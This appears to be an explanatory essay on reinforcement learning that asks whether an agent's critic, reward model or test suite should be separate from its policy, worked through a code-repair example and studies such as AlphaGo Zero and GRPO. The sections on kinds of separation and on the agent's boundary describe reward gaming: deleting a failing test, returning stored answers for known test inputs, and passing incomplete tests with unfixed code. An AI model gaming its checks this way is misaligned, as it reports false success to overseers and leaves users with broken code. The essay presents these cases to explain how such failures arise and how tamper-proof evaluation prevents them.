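# Should a General Agent Learn Its Evaluator Separately from Its Policy?

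## What a separate evaluator is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts toward the actions that scored higher. In supervised learning, by contrast, the system is given the correct answer for each training example. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train robots and game-playing programs, and they now use it on large language models that write and repair software. The part of a reinforcement learning system that chooses actions is its policy. Anything that scores the actions, plans or results is an evaluator.

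The evaluator may be a second neural network, a set of tests, a panel of people, or the acting model itself, grading its own work. Designers need to know whether keeping the evaluator apart from the policy makes an agent more capable or safer. There is also a philosophical question of whether a system is still a single agent when its evaluator has its own training and its own view of the task. Both questions are hard to discuss because "separate" covers at least four different arrangements and several quite different kinds of score have similar names.

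### A repair in three steps

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that computes the median of a list of numbers but gives wrong answers for lists of even length. In the first step, the agent picks the part of the code to change. In the second, it writes a change. In the third, it reviews the change, corrects it if necessary, and submits the program. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the submitted program works and 0 otherwise. It gets no reward for the first two steps.

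Most of the vocabulary for this comes from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. At each time step the agent receives a state (here, the code and whatever the agent has done so far) and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In a language model the smallest action is a single token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token. The three steps of the repair are larger than single tokens, which the framework allows because time steps can be any successive stages of a decision.

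Reward is the number that training is meant to raise. In *Introduction*, their opening chapter, Sutton and Barto treat it as the definition of the agent's goal and the main basis for changing the policy. When low reward follows an action, training can make that action less likely in the same situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole attempt, R₁ + R₂ + R₃, so in this example it is 1 for a working repair and 0 for a failed one. For tasks without a natural end, researchers usually multiply each reward by a discount rate for every step of delay. With a discount rate of 0.9, success on the third step would give a return of 0.81 from the start. Every repair attempt takes exactly three steps, so discounting would only rescale the return, and the numbers below are undiscounted.

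A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its current policy. Since the return here is either 1 or 0, the value of a state is the probability that the repair will succeed from there. For example, a policy might pick the faulty function half the time and succeed in 70% of those attempts. The other half of the time, it picks the wrong place and succeeds in only 10% of attempts. The value at the start is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. This calculation uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the average value of the states that may follow it, plus any reward collected on the way.

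The agent isn't given these values, so it has to estimate them. A critic is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a state. If the critic's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when the agent picks the faulty function, that choice has an advantage of 0.3, meaning it turned out that much better than predicted. Picking the wrong place has an advantage of −0.3. The critic thus evaluates the first step while the reward is still two steps away, and training can use that evaluation to adjust the policy.

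### Two kinds of score

Reward and value are easy to confuse because both are single numbers attached to what an agent does, and a neural network can produce either. In *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward and could not exist without it. They add that values matter more when making decisions and are much harder to obtain. An agent can also do without values. Genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, for example, run many fixed policies, then keep and vary those that collect the most reward. They never estimate the value of a state, but all such methods need some measure of success.

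The critic and the reward differ most clearly in whether training corrects their mistakes. If the critic puts the chance of success at 0.9 while only 40% of attempts succeed, further attempts will pull the estimate down. Now suppose the mistake is in the reward. The tests contain no lists of even length, so the unrepaired program passes them all, and every attempt that submits it earns 1. The critic will learn to predict this reward accurately, even though the program is still broken. Nothing inside the training loop exposes the error, so somebody outside has to notice it.

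This is also why Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, warn against using reward to give advice. They would reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game. Similarly, if the repair agent earned half a point as encouragement for changing a line in the faulty function, it could collect that reward on every attempt without fixing anything. Sutton and Barto suggest building such hints into the initial policy or initial value function, where later experience can override them.

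For the repair task, a test suite can compute the reward. It is a verifier, a program or model that checks whether a result is correct. Many tasks have no such check. For example, no program can settle whether an explanation of the bug is clear. For these tasks, developers may train a reward model, a learned function that supplies the reward, usually by fitting it to human or AI judgements. A reward model and a critic may have the same architecture and may even start as copies of the same network, but the critic predicts the reward that the policy will receive from the reward model.

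Training against any evaluator changes the policy. Researchers usually measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy. This is the average, over outputs sampled from the trained policy, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If training raises the probability of one particular edit from 10% to 100%, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3.

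### Four kinds of separation

An evaluator has separate weights if it shares no network parameters with the policy. It has a separate training signal if it learns from a different target. It has separate information if it receives inputs that the policy does not, or lacks inputs that the policy receives. It is under separate control if the agent cannot change it, either by acting on it or as a side effect of the agent's own training.

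The repair agent could work with any of these evaluators:

| Evaluator | Weights | Training signal | Information | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic built into the policy's network | Mostly shared | Separate | Shared | Partly separate |
| The policy's own model, judging in a fresh context | Shared | Shared, unless it also trains as a judge | Separate | Partly separate |
| Reward model on a disk that the agent can write to | Separate | Separate | Depends on the input | Not separate |
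| Tests in the agent's working folder | None to share | None | Shared | Not separate |
| Hidden tests on a locked machine | None to share | None | Separate | Separate |

The built-in critic is common in practice. One network processes the code and produces two outputs, the probabilities of the next action and an estimated value. The policy output learns to favour actions with a positive advantage. The value output has its own loss, typically the squared difference between prediction and return, so predicting 0.4 before a successful repair with a return of 1 gives a loss of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The two outputs share most of their weights but still learn different things. The critic can be controlled separately only in part, because each update to the policy also changes the layers the critic depends on.

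A model that judges its own repair in a fresh context is close to the reverse case. It has the same weights as the policy but receives only the original program and the proposed change, without the reasoning that led to the change. It therefore can't copy a mistake from that reasoning, though it may well make the same mistake again. Copying the weights into a second file would make them literally separate but would not prevent this, because an exact copy has every blind spot of the original until the two are trained differently.

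Controlling an evaluator is also different from having information about it, as test suites show. If the tests are in the agent's folder, the agent can delete the one that fails and collect its reward with the program still broken. This is wireheading, which means raising the measured reward by controlling the measurement instead of doing the task. Locking the file prevents this, but an agent that can still read the file can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. The reward is then just as false, even though the tests are intact and beyond the agent's control. So describing an evaluator as "independent" is not very informative without saying which kind of independence it has.

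### Where the textbook draws the agent's boundary

In reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. This follows a more general rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside the agent. They always treat reward this way because its computation defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite it would no longer face a task.

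This draws the agent's boundary much more narrowly than common sense would. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors are outside the agent, as are an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. Rewards are also outside, even though an animal presumably computes them within its body. The repair agent includes the choice of what to change and what to write, while the files, the interpreter that runs the program and the tests are part of the environment.

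Sutton and Barto place the boundary between agent and environment at "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". They point out that a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. By this rule, the reward is external even to an agent that has read every test. The rule requires only that the agent not control the reward, whatever the agent knows about it, so it doesn't protect against stored answers.

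It is also a rule about how to describe a problem, and describing a reward as external does not make it secure. Suppose that a small program, the harness, gives a reward of 1 whenever the tests in a file pass, and that the agent can edit the file. Mathematically, deleting the failing test is an action that is certain to earn a reward of 1, so the best policy takes it, and nothing in the equations marks this as cheating. The rule still holds, because the agent cannot change the harness. The designers meant the tests to be fixed too, but only the harness is actually beyond the agent's control. The formalism assumes that the agent cannot tamper with its reward, and engineers have to ensure that this is true.

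Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook has a similar requirement, according to Alex's Notes, a reader's published notes on the book. Its learning agent has a component that acts, a component that improves the first, and a critic that reports how well the agent is doing against a fixed performance standard. The agent needs this standard because its perceptions alone don't show whether it is doing well. For example, without a standard it can't tell that the line "all tests passed" is a good result. The standard must lie outside the agent so that the agent cannot adjust it to fit its own behaviour. This critic differs from the reinforcement learning critic defined above, which predicts a return instead of applying a standard, but both books hold that the measure of success should be out of the agent's reach.

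Neither requirement settles whether the reinforcement learning critic is inside or outside the agent. Sutton and Barto define the agent as the learner and decision maker, and on any natural reading a learner's value estimates are part of it. But the policy cannot set the critic's estimates at will, since its actions affect them only through training. Applying the control rule strictly to the policy alone would therefore put the critic outside the agent, with the files and the tests.

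Sutton and Barto accept this kind of ambiguity in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where the boundary between agent and environment depends on the purpose. A driver's actions might be muscle twitches, turns of the steering wheel or choices of destination, and they leave it as an exercise whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. Gupta (2024) goes further in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggesting that the line between actions and observations can shift within one agent's lifetime as its control and understanding grow. On that view, a test file could start as something the agent only observes and become something it acts on, without anyone redesigning the system.

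The number of agents is equally flexible, since a complicated robot may contain many, each with its own boundary. *Introduction* gives the example of an agent that only monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to its control system, so its environment includes the rest of the robot. A model that judges repairs could also be an agent. If it learns by reinforcement, with its verdicts as actions and a reward for correct ones, it meets the definition as well as the policy does. A critic that only fits its predictions to past returns meets it less clearly, because it selects no actions. The count would then depend on how engineers trained the evaluator, which seems a weak reason to call a system one agent or two. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field has concentrated on modelling environments and has treated the agent as little more than the means of delivering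 a solution. A theory built that way can specify an agent's task precisely but gives little basis for deciding which parts of a system make up a single agent.

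## How a critic trains a policy, and whether they should share a network

A critic usually affects an agent's behaviour through training. After each action, the training algorithm compares the critic's new estimate of success with its previous one and uses the difference to adjust the policy. Actor-critic methods train the policy (the actor) and the critic together.

In 1983, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson described an influential early system in which a critic trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The only outside signal was a penalty when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. This penalty could come long after the push that caused it. One element, the policy, chose the pushes. Another, the "adaptive critic element", learned to predict the penalty and gave the policy a training signal at every step. The two elements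 received the same input and had separate weights. Later designers could have the policy and critic share a neural network, and experiments have had mixed results on whether sharing helps.

### One update of the repair agent

In the simplest actor-critic method, every action leads to one update:

1. The policy samples an action a in the current state s.
2. The environment returns a reward r and a new state s′.
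3. The algorithm computes the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the critic's estimate and γ is the discount rate.
4. The critic moves its estimate for s by a fraction α of the error: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.
5. The policy's parameters θ change by βδ∇log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of the action and β is a step size.

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(a|s) makes the chosen action more likely. The update follows this direction when the error is positive and reverses it when the error is negative.

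In the repair example, suppose the critic's estimate is 0.4 at the start, 0.7 once the agent has picked the faulty function and 0.6 once it has written its change. The submitted program works, so the final reward is 1. Nothing follows submission, so the value after it is 0. Without discounting, the temporal-difference errors are:

- Picking the function: 0 + 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3
- Writing the change: 0 + 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1
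- Reviewing and submitting: 1 + 0 − 0.6 = +0.4

With α = 0.1, the first error raises the critic's estimate for the start from 0.4 to 0.43. Suppose the policy's first choice depends on a single parameter, the log-odds of picking the faulty function. At a probability of 50%, the log-odds are 0 and the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With β = 1, the log-odds rise by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which raises the probability to about 53.7%. If the agent had picked the wrong place and the estimate had fallen to 0.1, the error would have been −0.3 and the gradient −0.5. Their product is also 0.15, so the log-odds of picking the faulty function would have risen by the same amount.

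### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

A policy can learn without any critic. Let J be the expected return and Gₜ the return from step t onward. The policy gradient, which is the direction that raises J fastest, is then

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

The algorithm runs an attempt and weights each action's gradient by the return that followed. The resulting update points in the right direction on average, but the update from any single attempt is unreliable. If the repair fails, the return is 0 and the policy doesn't change. If it succeeds, every action in the attempt becomes more likely, including any that lowered the chance of success.

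The remedy is to replace Gₜ with Gₜ − b(sₜ), where b is a baseline, usually the critic's estimate for the state. In some training of language models, the baseline is the average reward of other attempts at the same task. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. To prove this, fix a state s and average the subtracted term over the actions that the policy might take:

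Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s)
= b(s) Σₐ π(a|s) ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)
= b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s)
= b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s)
= b(s) ∇1 = 0.

The second line uses the fact that the gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. It also moves b(s) outside the sum, which is allowed only because b(s) is the same for every action. The last line holds because the probabilities add up to 1 however the parameters change.

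The first choice in the repair illustrates this. The right pick succeeds 70% of the time and the wrong one 10%, and the policy is equally likely to make either. Without a baseline, the expected gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. With a baseline of 0.4, it is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3, also 0.15. But the variance of the gradient from a single attempt falls from 0.0775 to 0.0375, so the agent needs about half as many attempts for an equally precise estimate. If the baseline instead depended on the action, and was 0.7 after the right pick and 0.1 after the wrong one, both picks would score zero on average and the policy would stop learning which is better.

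The proof does not require the baseline to be accurate. A critic that only supplies a baseline can be badly wrong, and the policy will still move in the right direction on average, though more slowly.

### Where the critic introduces bias

The temporal-difference error uses the critic twice, subtracting V(s) and substituting V(s′) for the rest of the return. The proof covers only the subtraction, because the next state s′ depends on the action.

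If the critic is accurate, this substitution removes the noise that luck in the later steps adds to the gradient. With estimates of exactly 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, the first choice always produces an error of +0.3 or −0.3, and every attempt gives the same gradient of 0.15.

Now suppose the critic is right about the 0.7 but estimates 0.6 after the agent writes its change, when such a change leads to success 90% of the time. The correct advantage for writing it is 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2, but the temporal-difference error is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 on every attempt, so training makes a good change less likely. More attempts don't help until the critic improves. If training instead waits for the full return, the advantage estimate is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 in 90% of attempts and 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 in the rest. These estimates are noisy, but they average to the correct +0.2.

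The critic's training has the same weakness. The estimate for the start moves toward 0.7 before the agent has earned any reward, so a mistake in the later estimate spreads to the earlier one. The target comes from the reward alone only at the last step. Over repeated attempts, corrections from that step spread backward through the earlier states. With a separate table entry for each state and a fixed policy, the estimates approach the true values. A neural network shares its weights across states, and the policy it evaluates keeps changing, so some error usually remains.

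Most modern systems compromise between the two methods with generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the current and later errors with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ is 0, this is the temporal-difference error. When λ is 1, it is the full return minus the critic's estimate. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, set λ to 0.95. The successful repair gives these advantages, again without discounting:

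| Step | Estimate before the step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the function | 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.57 | +0.6 |
| Write the change | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.28 | +0.3 |
| Review and submit | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The methods differ most in how they treat writing the change. If the critic's estimates are right, the change was a slight mistake that the review made up for, and only the first method discourages it. If the critic's estimate of 0.6 was too low, the first method penalises good work.

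### The critic has no standard of its own

A critic learns to predict whatever reward it receives, as with the incomplete tests in the previous section. Suppose the designers reversed the reward, giving 1 for a broken program and 0 for a working one. The same critic, with the same update rule, would learn that the starting state is worth 0.6 instead of 0.4, because 60% of attempts fail. It would train the policy to break programs. If the reward were always 0, the last error in the example would be 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and over many attempts all the critic's estimates would fall to zero.

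Giving the critic a network, data and machine separate from the policy's may improve learning, but it doesn't provide an independent check on the goal.

### Agents that keep the critic

Many actor-critic systems need the critic only during training. The finished repair agent would choose its actions using the policy alone, so its developers could delete the critic without changing the agent's behavior.

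*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network has two outputs, a policy that gives a probability for each move and a value that predicts the winner. During self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations for each move. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to the policy's probability for the move divided by one plus the number of earlier visits, so it favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages along the path. After all the simulations, the program plays a move that the search visited often.

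Training uses the results of this search. The loss for each position is

(z − v)² − πᵀlog p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is +1 or −1 depending on who won, v is the predicted value, π is the search's distribution over moves and p is the network's own distribution. The last term discourages large weights. The policy thus learns to imitate the search, and the critic improves the policy by making the search better. AlphaZero, the program's successor, used the same arrangement for chess and shogi as well.

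The search greatly improves play. Choosing the network's most probable move without any lookahead gave a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The full program, with search, reached 5,185. The search uses the policy's suggestions as well as the value estimates, so the gain can't be attributed to the value estimates alone.

Keeping the critic also lets its mistakes affect play directly. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned self-play games when the search value fell below a threshold. Silver and colleagues turned resignation off in 10% of self-play games and played them to the end to keep the share of wrongly resigned games below 5%. They could check this because the rules of Go determine the winner regardless of what the network predicts.

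Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, has no separate policy at all. It learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from some random choices for exploration. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

If the values are 0.7 for picking the faulty function and 0.1 for picking the wrong place, the agent picks the faulty function. If training pushed the first value below the second, the agent would immediately pick the wrong place instead, with no policy update. The evaluator and the policy are the same function, though the reward still comes from outside it.

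Using the same function to choose actions and score them is known to produce overestimates. Suppose two possible edits each succeed half the time, but their estimated success rates are 0.4 and 0.6. The errors average to zero, but the update uses the maximum, 0.6, and passes this overestimate back to earlier states. A standard remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, choosing the action with one and scoring it with the other. So separating choosing from scoring can help even in a method with no separate policy.

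### AlphaGo Zero's case for one network

Designers of an agent with a policy and a critic have to decide whether the two should share a network. Both need to interpret the same input, so features learned for one may help the other, but they may also need different features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for prediction but poor for choosing actions, and that if the policy's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training.

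The best-known evidence for sharing comes from Go. The first AlphaGo had a policy network, which learned from human games and then from self-play, and a value network, which learned to predict the winner when the policy network played itself. AlphaGo Zero replaced them with a single network. It also dropped the human data and changed the network architecture, so its 100–0 victory over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol is weak evidence about the effect of sharing.

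Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games. The policy and value parts were either separate or combined, and the layers were either the older convolutional kind or the newer residual kind. Each network played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move. Switching to residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value parts added about another 600. By the standard Elo formula, a 600-point lead means an expected score of about 97%.

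The combined network was slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves but better at predicting winners. Silver and colleagues attribute part of the gain to computational efficiency, since one network does the work of two. They give more weight to regularisation, meaning that the two objectives push the network toward features useful for both tasks instead of quirks of the training data. The experiment doesn't measure how much each contributes, and a network that needs less computation has an obvious advantage when time per move is limited.

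There are other reasons not to generalise from this result. All four networks learned from a fixed set of games generated by a strong player, so the test left out the feedback between a changing policy and its critic. The policy also learned from an unusually informative target, the full distribution over moves produced by a search, whereas policy gradients in most reinforcement learning are very noisy. Finally, Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the program's much greater strength to the change of algorithm more than to the single network or the simpler inputs.

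Even in Go, the two objectives needed careful balancing. When Silver and colleagues trained the combined network on human games, they multiplied the value loss by 0.01 to stop the network from overfitting to the outcomes. In self-play they weighted the two losses equally.

### Shielding the policy from the critic's errors

Much of the evidence against ordinary sharing comes from Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. The agent sees only images. Researchers can train it on some levels and test it on others to see whether it learned to play or only memorised the training levels.

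The usual starting point is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far one round of training can move the policy. With a typical setting, moving an action's probability more than 20% from its old level in the favoured direction does not improve the objective further. Cobbe and colleagues identified two problems with running PPO on a shared network. First, the policy and critic losses need a relative weight, and with any weight one loss may interfere with the other. Second, the policy and critic have to reuse each batch of experience equally often, although the best amount of reuse differs between them.

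Phasic Policy Gradient uses two networks and alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the policy and critic train separately. After 32 rounds, an auxiliary phase trains the policy network to predict values through an extra output. A penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy keeps the agent's behaviour nearly the same while the network's features change. The policy network thus gains useful features from predicting values without constant interference from the value loss.

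In nearly every game, this method learned from fewer samples than a carefully tuned PPO. The policy needed only one pass through each batch, while extra value training kept improving results up to about six passes. PPO did best with three passes for both, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that only the critic benefited from the extra passes. *DNA* (2022) argues that policy learning is much noisier than value learning, so its method also gives each its own network and settings, and transfers knowledge between them in a separate phase.

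Separate weights turned out not to be essential. Cobbe and colleagues also built a version with one network, in which they blocked the value loss from changing the shared layers during the policy phase. It performed almost as well as the version with two. Ordinary PPO, however, did much worse with two fully separate networks than with a shared one, and in many games the separate networks made no progress. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that sharing matters here because the input is an image, and the value loss helps the network learn visual features that are hard to learn from the noisy policy gradient. They note that sharing is often unnecessary in tasks with simpler inputs.

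Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the features learned to predict value can themselves harm a policy that shares them. They compare two levels of the game Ninja whose opening scenes differ only in appearance. In both, the agent should go right, and it earns 10 points at the goal, but one level takes 24 steps and the other 50. With a discount rate of 0.99, for example, the opening scenes would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1. The opening scene doesn't show how long the level is, so the network can only predict these values by memorising an irrelevant detail, such as the background colour. In a shared network, the policy may come to depend on that colour too, and then fail on new levels.

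Their solution, called DAAC, has a separate critic and trains the policy network to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage compares actions within a state, so it should depend less on how many steps remain. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. With PPO's score set to 100, the results were:

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
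| Phasic Policy Gradient | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |

The ranking reverses between the columns, as the memorisation argument predicts. The lead on unseen levels is modest, since scores varied by about 6 points between runs. In a more informative experiment on four games, Raileanu and Fergus kept the separate critic but had the policy network predict values again, and performance on unseen levels fell. So a separate critic network wasn't enough to prevent the problem. This result and the one-network version of Phasic Policy Gradient suggest that the number of networks matters less than which errors shape the policy's features.

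Raileanu and Fergus also found that PPO agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but played new levels better. This is weak evidence for their account, because training on more levels makes values harder to memorise and gives the policy more varied practice. The two trends could therefore appear together even if accurate value prediction did no harm.

### What separate networks learn

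A later study measured the difference between policy features and critic features directly. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how much information each network's features carried about several aspects of the game. For PPO on Procgen, these are the changes relative to a shared network:

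| Information in the features | Policy network | Critic network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features became much more specific to the training levels, while the policy's features became less specific to them. Garcin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap between the average return on training levels and the average return on all levels. The bound grows with the square root of the information that the policy's features carry about which level the agent is in, and shrinks as the number of training levels increases.

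They give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and must accept or reject each one. The policy depends only on whether the current part is defective, while the critic depends on how many parts are left, since that determines how much reward is still to come. A compact representation may therefore be unable to serve both, because one that keeps only what the critic needs lacks the information for deciding which parts to reject. A large enough shared network could store both kinds of information, so the example doesn't show that sharing must fail. In their experiments, though, a PPO agent with separate networks outperformed one with a shared network and four times as many parameters. The models in that comparison had roughly 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has, so the advantage may not carry over to much larger systems.

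Garcin and colleagues also found that plain separation improved PPO's scores on both training and unseen levels. This contradicts the earlier experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, in which plain separation made performance much worse on the same benchmark. Garcin and colleagues cite *Phasic Policy Gradient* as support for full separation, but that method deliberately passes value information into the policy network. The results may differ because of implementation or tuning, which only a direct comparison could settle. Garcin and colleagues suggest that value training helps in Phasic Policy Gradient because the auxiliary phase draws on many rounds of experience at once, and varied data favours features that hold across levels over those that identify a particular level. In their tests, the policy improved only when such batches were large and varied.

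The separate policy network carried 37% more information about value than the shared network did, although it was never trained on a value loss. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the policy network had become better at extracting value information from its observations, or whether the agent was visiting situations that contained more of it. The fraction of available value information that the network extracted barely changed, while the amount in the observations rose. They conclude that the critic, through the advantages it supplies, steers the agent toward experience that suits the critic's learning.

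This steering usually made performance worse. In one test, an extra objective made the critic arrange its features according to differences in value. The agent's observations then became more informative about value, but it played worse. The baseline proof doesn't rule this out, because PPO uses the critic's later estimates as well as its baseline, and it learns from finite batches, where a change in noise can lead to a different policy. Even with its own network, a critic learns from experience that the policy collects and influences what the policy collects next.

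## Language models trained without a critic, and the case for bringing it back

A critic for a language model has usually been about as large as the model itself, while a critic for a game-playing agent can be a small network. Reinforcement learning was first used on large language models at scale in 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the typical critic of that period as a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. To estimate whether a half-finished repair will work, a critic has to understand the code and the reasoning so far, which takes much of the ability needed to write them. A critic copied from the model starts with that ability.

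The critic also requires a lot of computation. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, count the arithmetic operations per parameter and token. The policy needs about 2 to generate a token, 2 to recompute its probability and 6 to train on it, or 10 in all. An equally large critic needs 2 more to make its estimate and 6 more to train, bringing the total to 18. Removing the critic therefore saves about 44% of the computation, as well as the memory for a second model and its training state.

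### The group average

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024. GRPO has the policy answer the same prompt several times and uses the mean reward of those answers, instead of a critic's estimate, as the baseline for each one.

Suppose the repair agent makes four attempts at the same bug and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each failed one −0.5. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.5, which makes the advantages +1 and −1. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

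The group mean includes the attempt's own reward, so it depends on the attempt's actions and the proof that baselines are safe does not apply. The leave-one-out variant averages only the other attempts' rewards. A successful attempt then has a baseline of (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3, and a failed one has an advantage of −2/3. GRPO's advantages of ±0.5 are three quarters as large. For a group of K attempts the ratio is (K − 1)/K, so including the attempt's own reward only shortens the step.

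The greater loss is credit for single steps. Suppose one attempt picks the faulty function, writes a bad change and fails. An accurate critic would put the chance of success at 0.4 at the start, 0.7 after the pick and 0.2 after the change. If the group average is also 0.4, the methods give these advantages:

| Step | Critic's estimate before the step | Group average | Critic, λ = 1 | Critic, λ = 0 |
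|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the function | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Write the change | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Review and submit | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The group average penalises the good pick as much as the bad change, so the policy has to learn that the pick was good from other attempts where it led to success. With λ = 1, the setting in nearly all the experiments below, the critic still penalises the good pick in this attempt but puts most of the penalty on the change. Only λ = 0 rewards the pick immediately, but it also lets the critic's errors bias the policy.

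Larger groups make the average more accurate but don't help evaluate individual steps within an attempt. When half of all attempts succeed, the leave-one-out average of 8 attempts has a standard error of 0.19, and doubling the group only reduces it to 0.13. Training also has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group.

Even so, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a June 2026 survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, found that methods without a critic dominate current practice. Critics had a reputation for being unreliable and needing a lot of computing resources. Some of that reputation may come from poor settings. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that several earlier comparisons used values of λ far too low for long answers. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens ahead keeps less than 1% of its weight. When they lowered λ from 1 to 0.999888, which preserves about 40% of the weight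 over 8,192 tokens, their critics trained clearly better policies. A coarse search over λ would miss this range.

### A critic that has the answer

In August 2026, Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI proposed a privileged value function, a critic that receives information the policy doesn't have. For a repair task, the critic could receive a known correct patch along with the agent's unfinished attempt. The policy must not receive the patch, because it would learn to copy it and would have nothing to copy when a user brought a new bug. The critic can safely depend on the patch because the finished agent runs without a critic.

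The gradient is guaranteed to stay unbiased if the hidden information z is independent of the next token, given everything the policy has written so far. The baseline b(s, z) then has the same expected value whichever token the policy chooses, so its contribution to the gradient still averages to zero. A reference solution qualifies because it existed before the attempt. Other attempts in the group also qualify, even with their rewards, because the policy sampled them independently. An attempt's own later tokens and reward don't qualify. A critic given the reward would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would stop learning.

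For a perfect predictor, extra information can only reduce the expected squared error. A real critic has to learn to use it, and a long block of extra text could make its predictions worse. To find out, Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on three sets of tasks. They compared the privileged critic with an ordinary critic and with the group average:

| Task | Attempts per prompt | What only the critic receives | Outcome |
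|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (short generated puzzles) | 1 | The correct answer | The ordinary critic's policy levels off earlier |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | The correct answer | A small gain; both critics beat the group average |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's input or output) | 4 | The other three attempts and their rewards | The ordinary critic is slightly below the group average, the privileged one above it |
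| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | The solved grid | The largest gain over the ordinary critic |

The privileged critic performed best in all four settings. It also explained more of the variation in reward than the ordinary critic, and here too the gap was widest in Sudoku. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a half-filled grid can still be completed, while a critic given the solved grid only has to compare the two. The CodeIO result may matter more in practice, because that critic needed only attempts already produced during training, not a reference solution.

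These results are on the training tasks, from two or three runs each. Each critic run needed two more eight-processor machines than the group average did. The two kinds of critic had identical resources, so the evidence that hidden information improves a critic is stronger than the evidence that a critic is worth the extra hardware.

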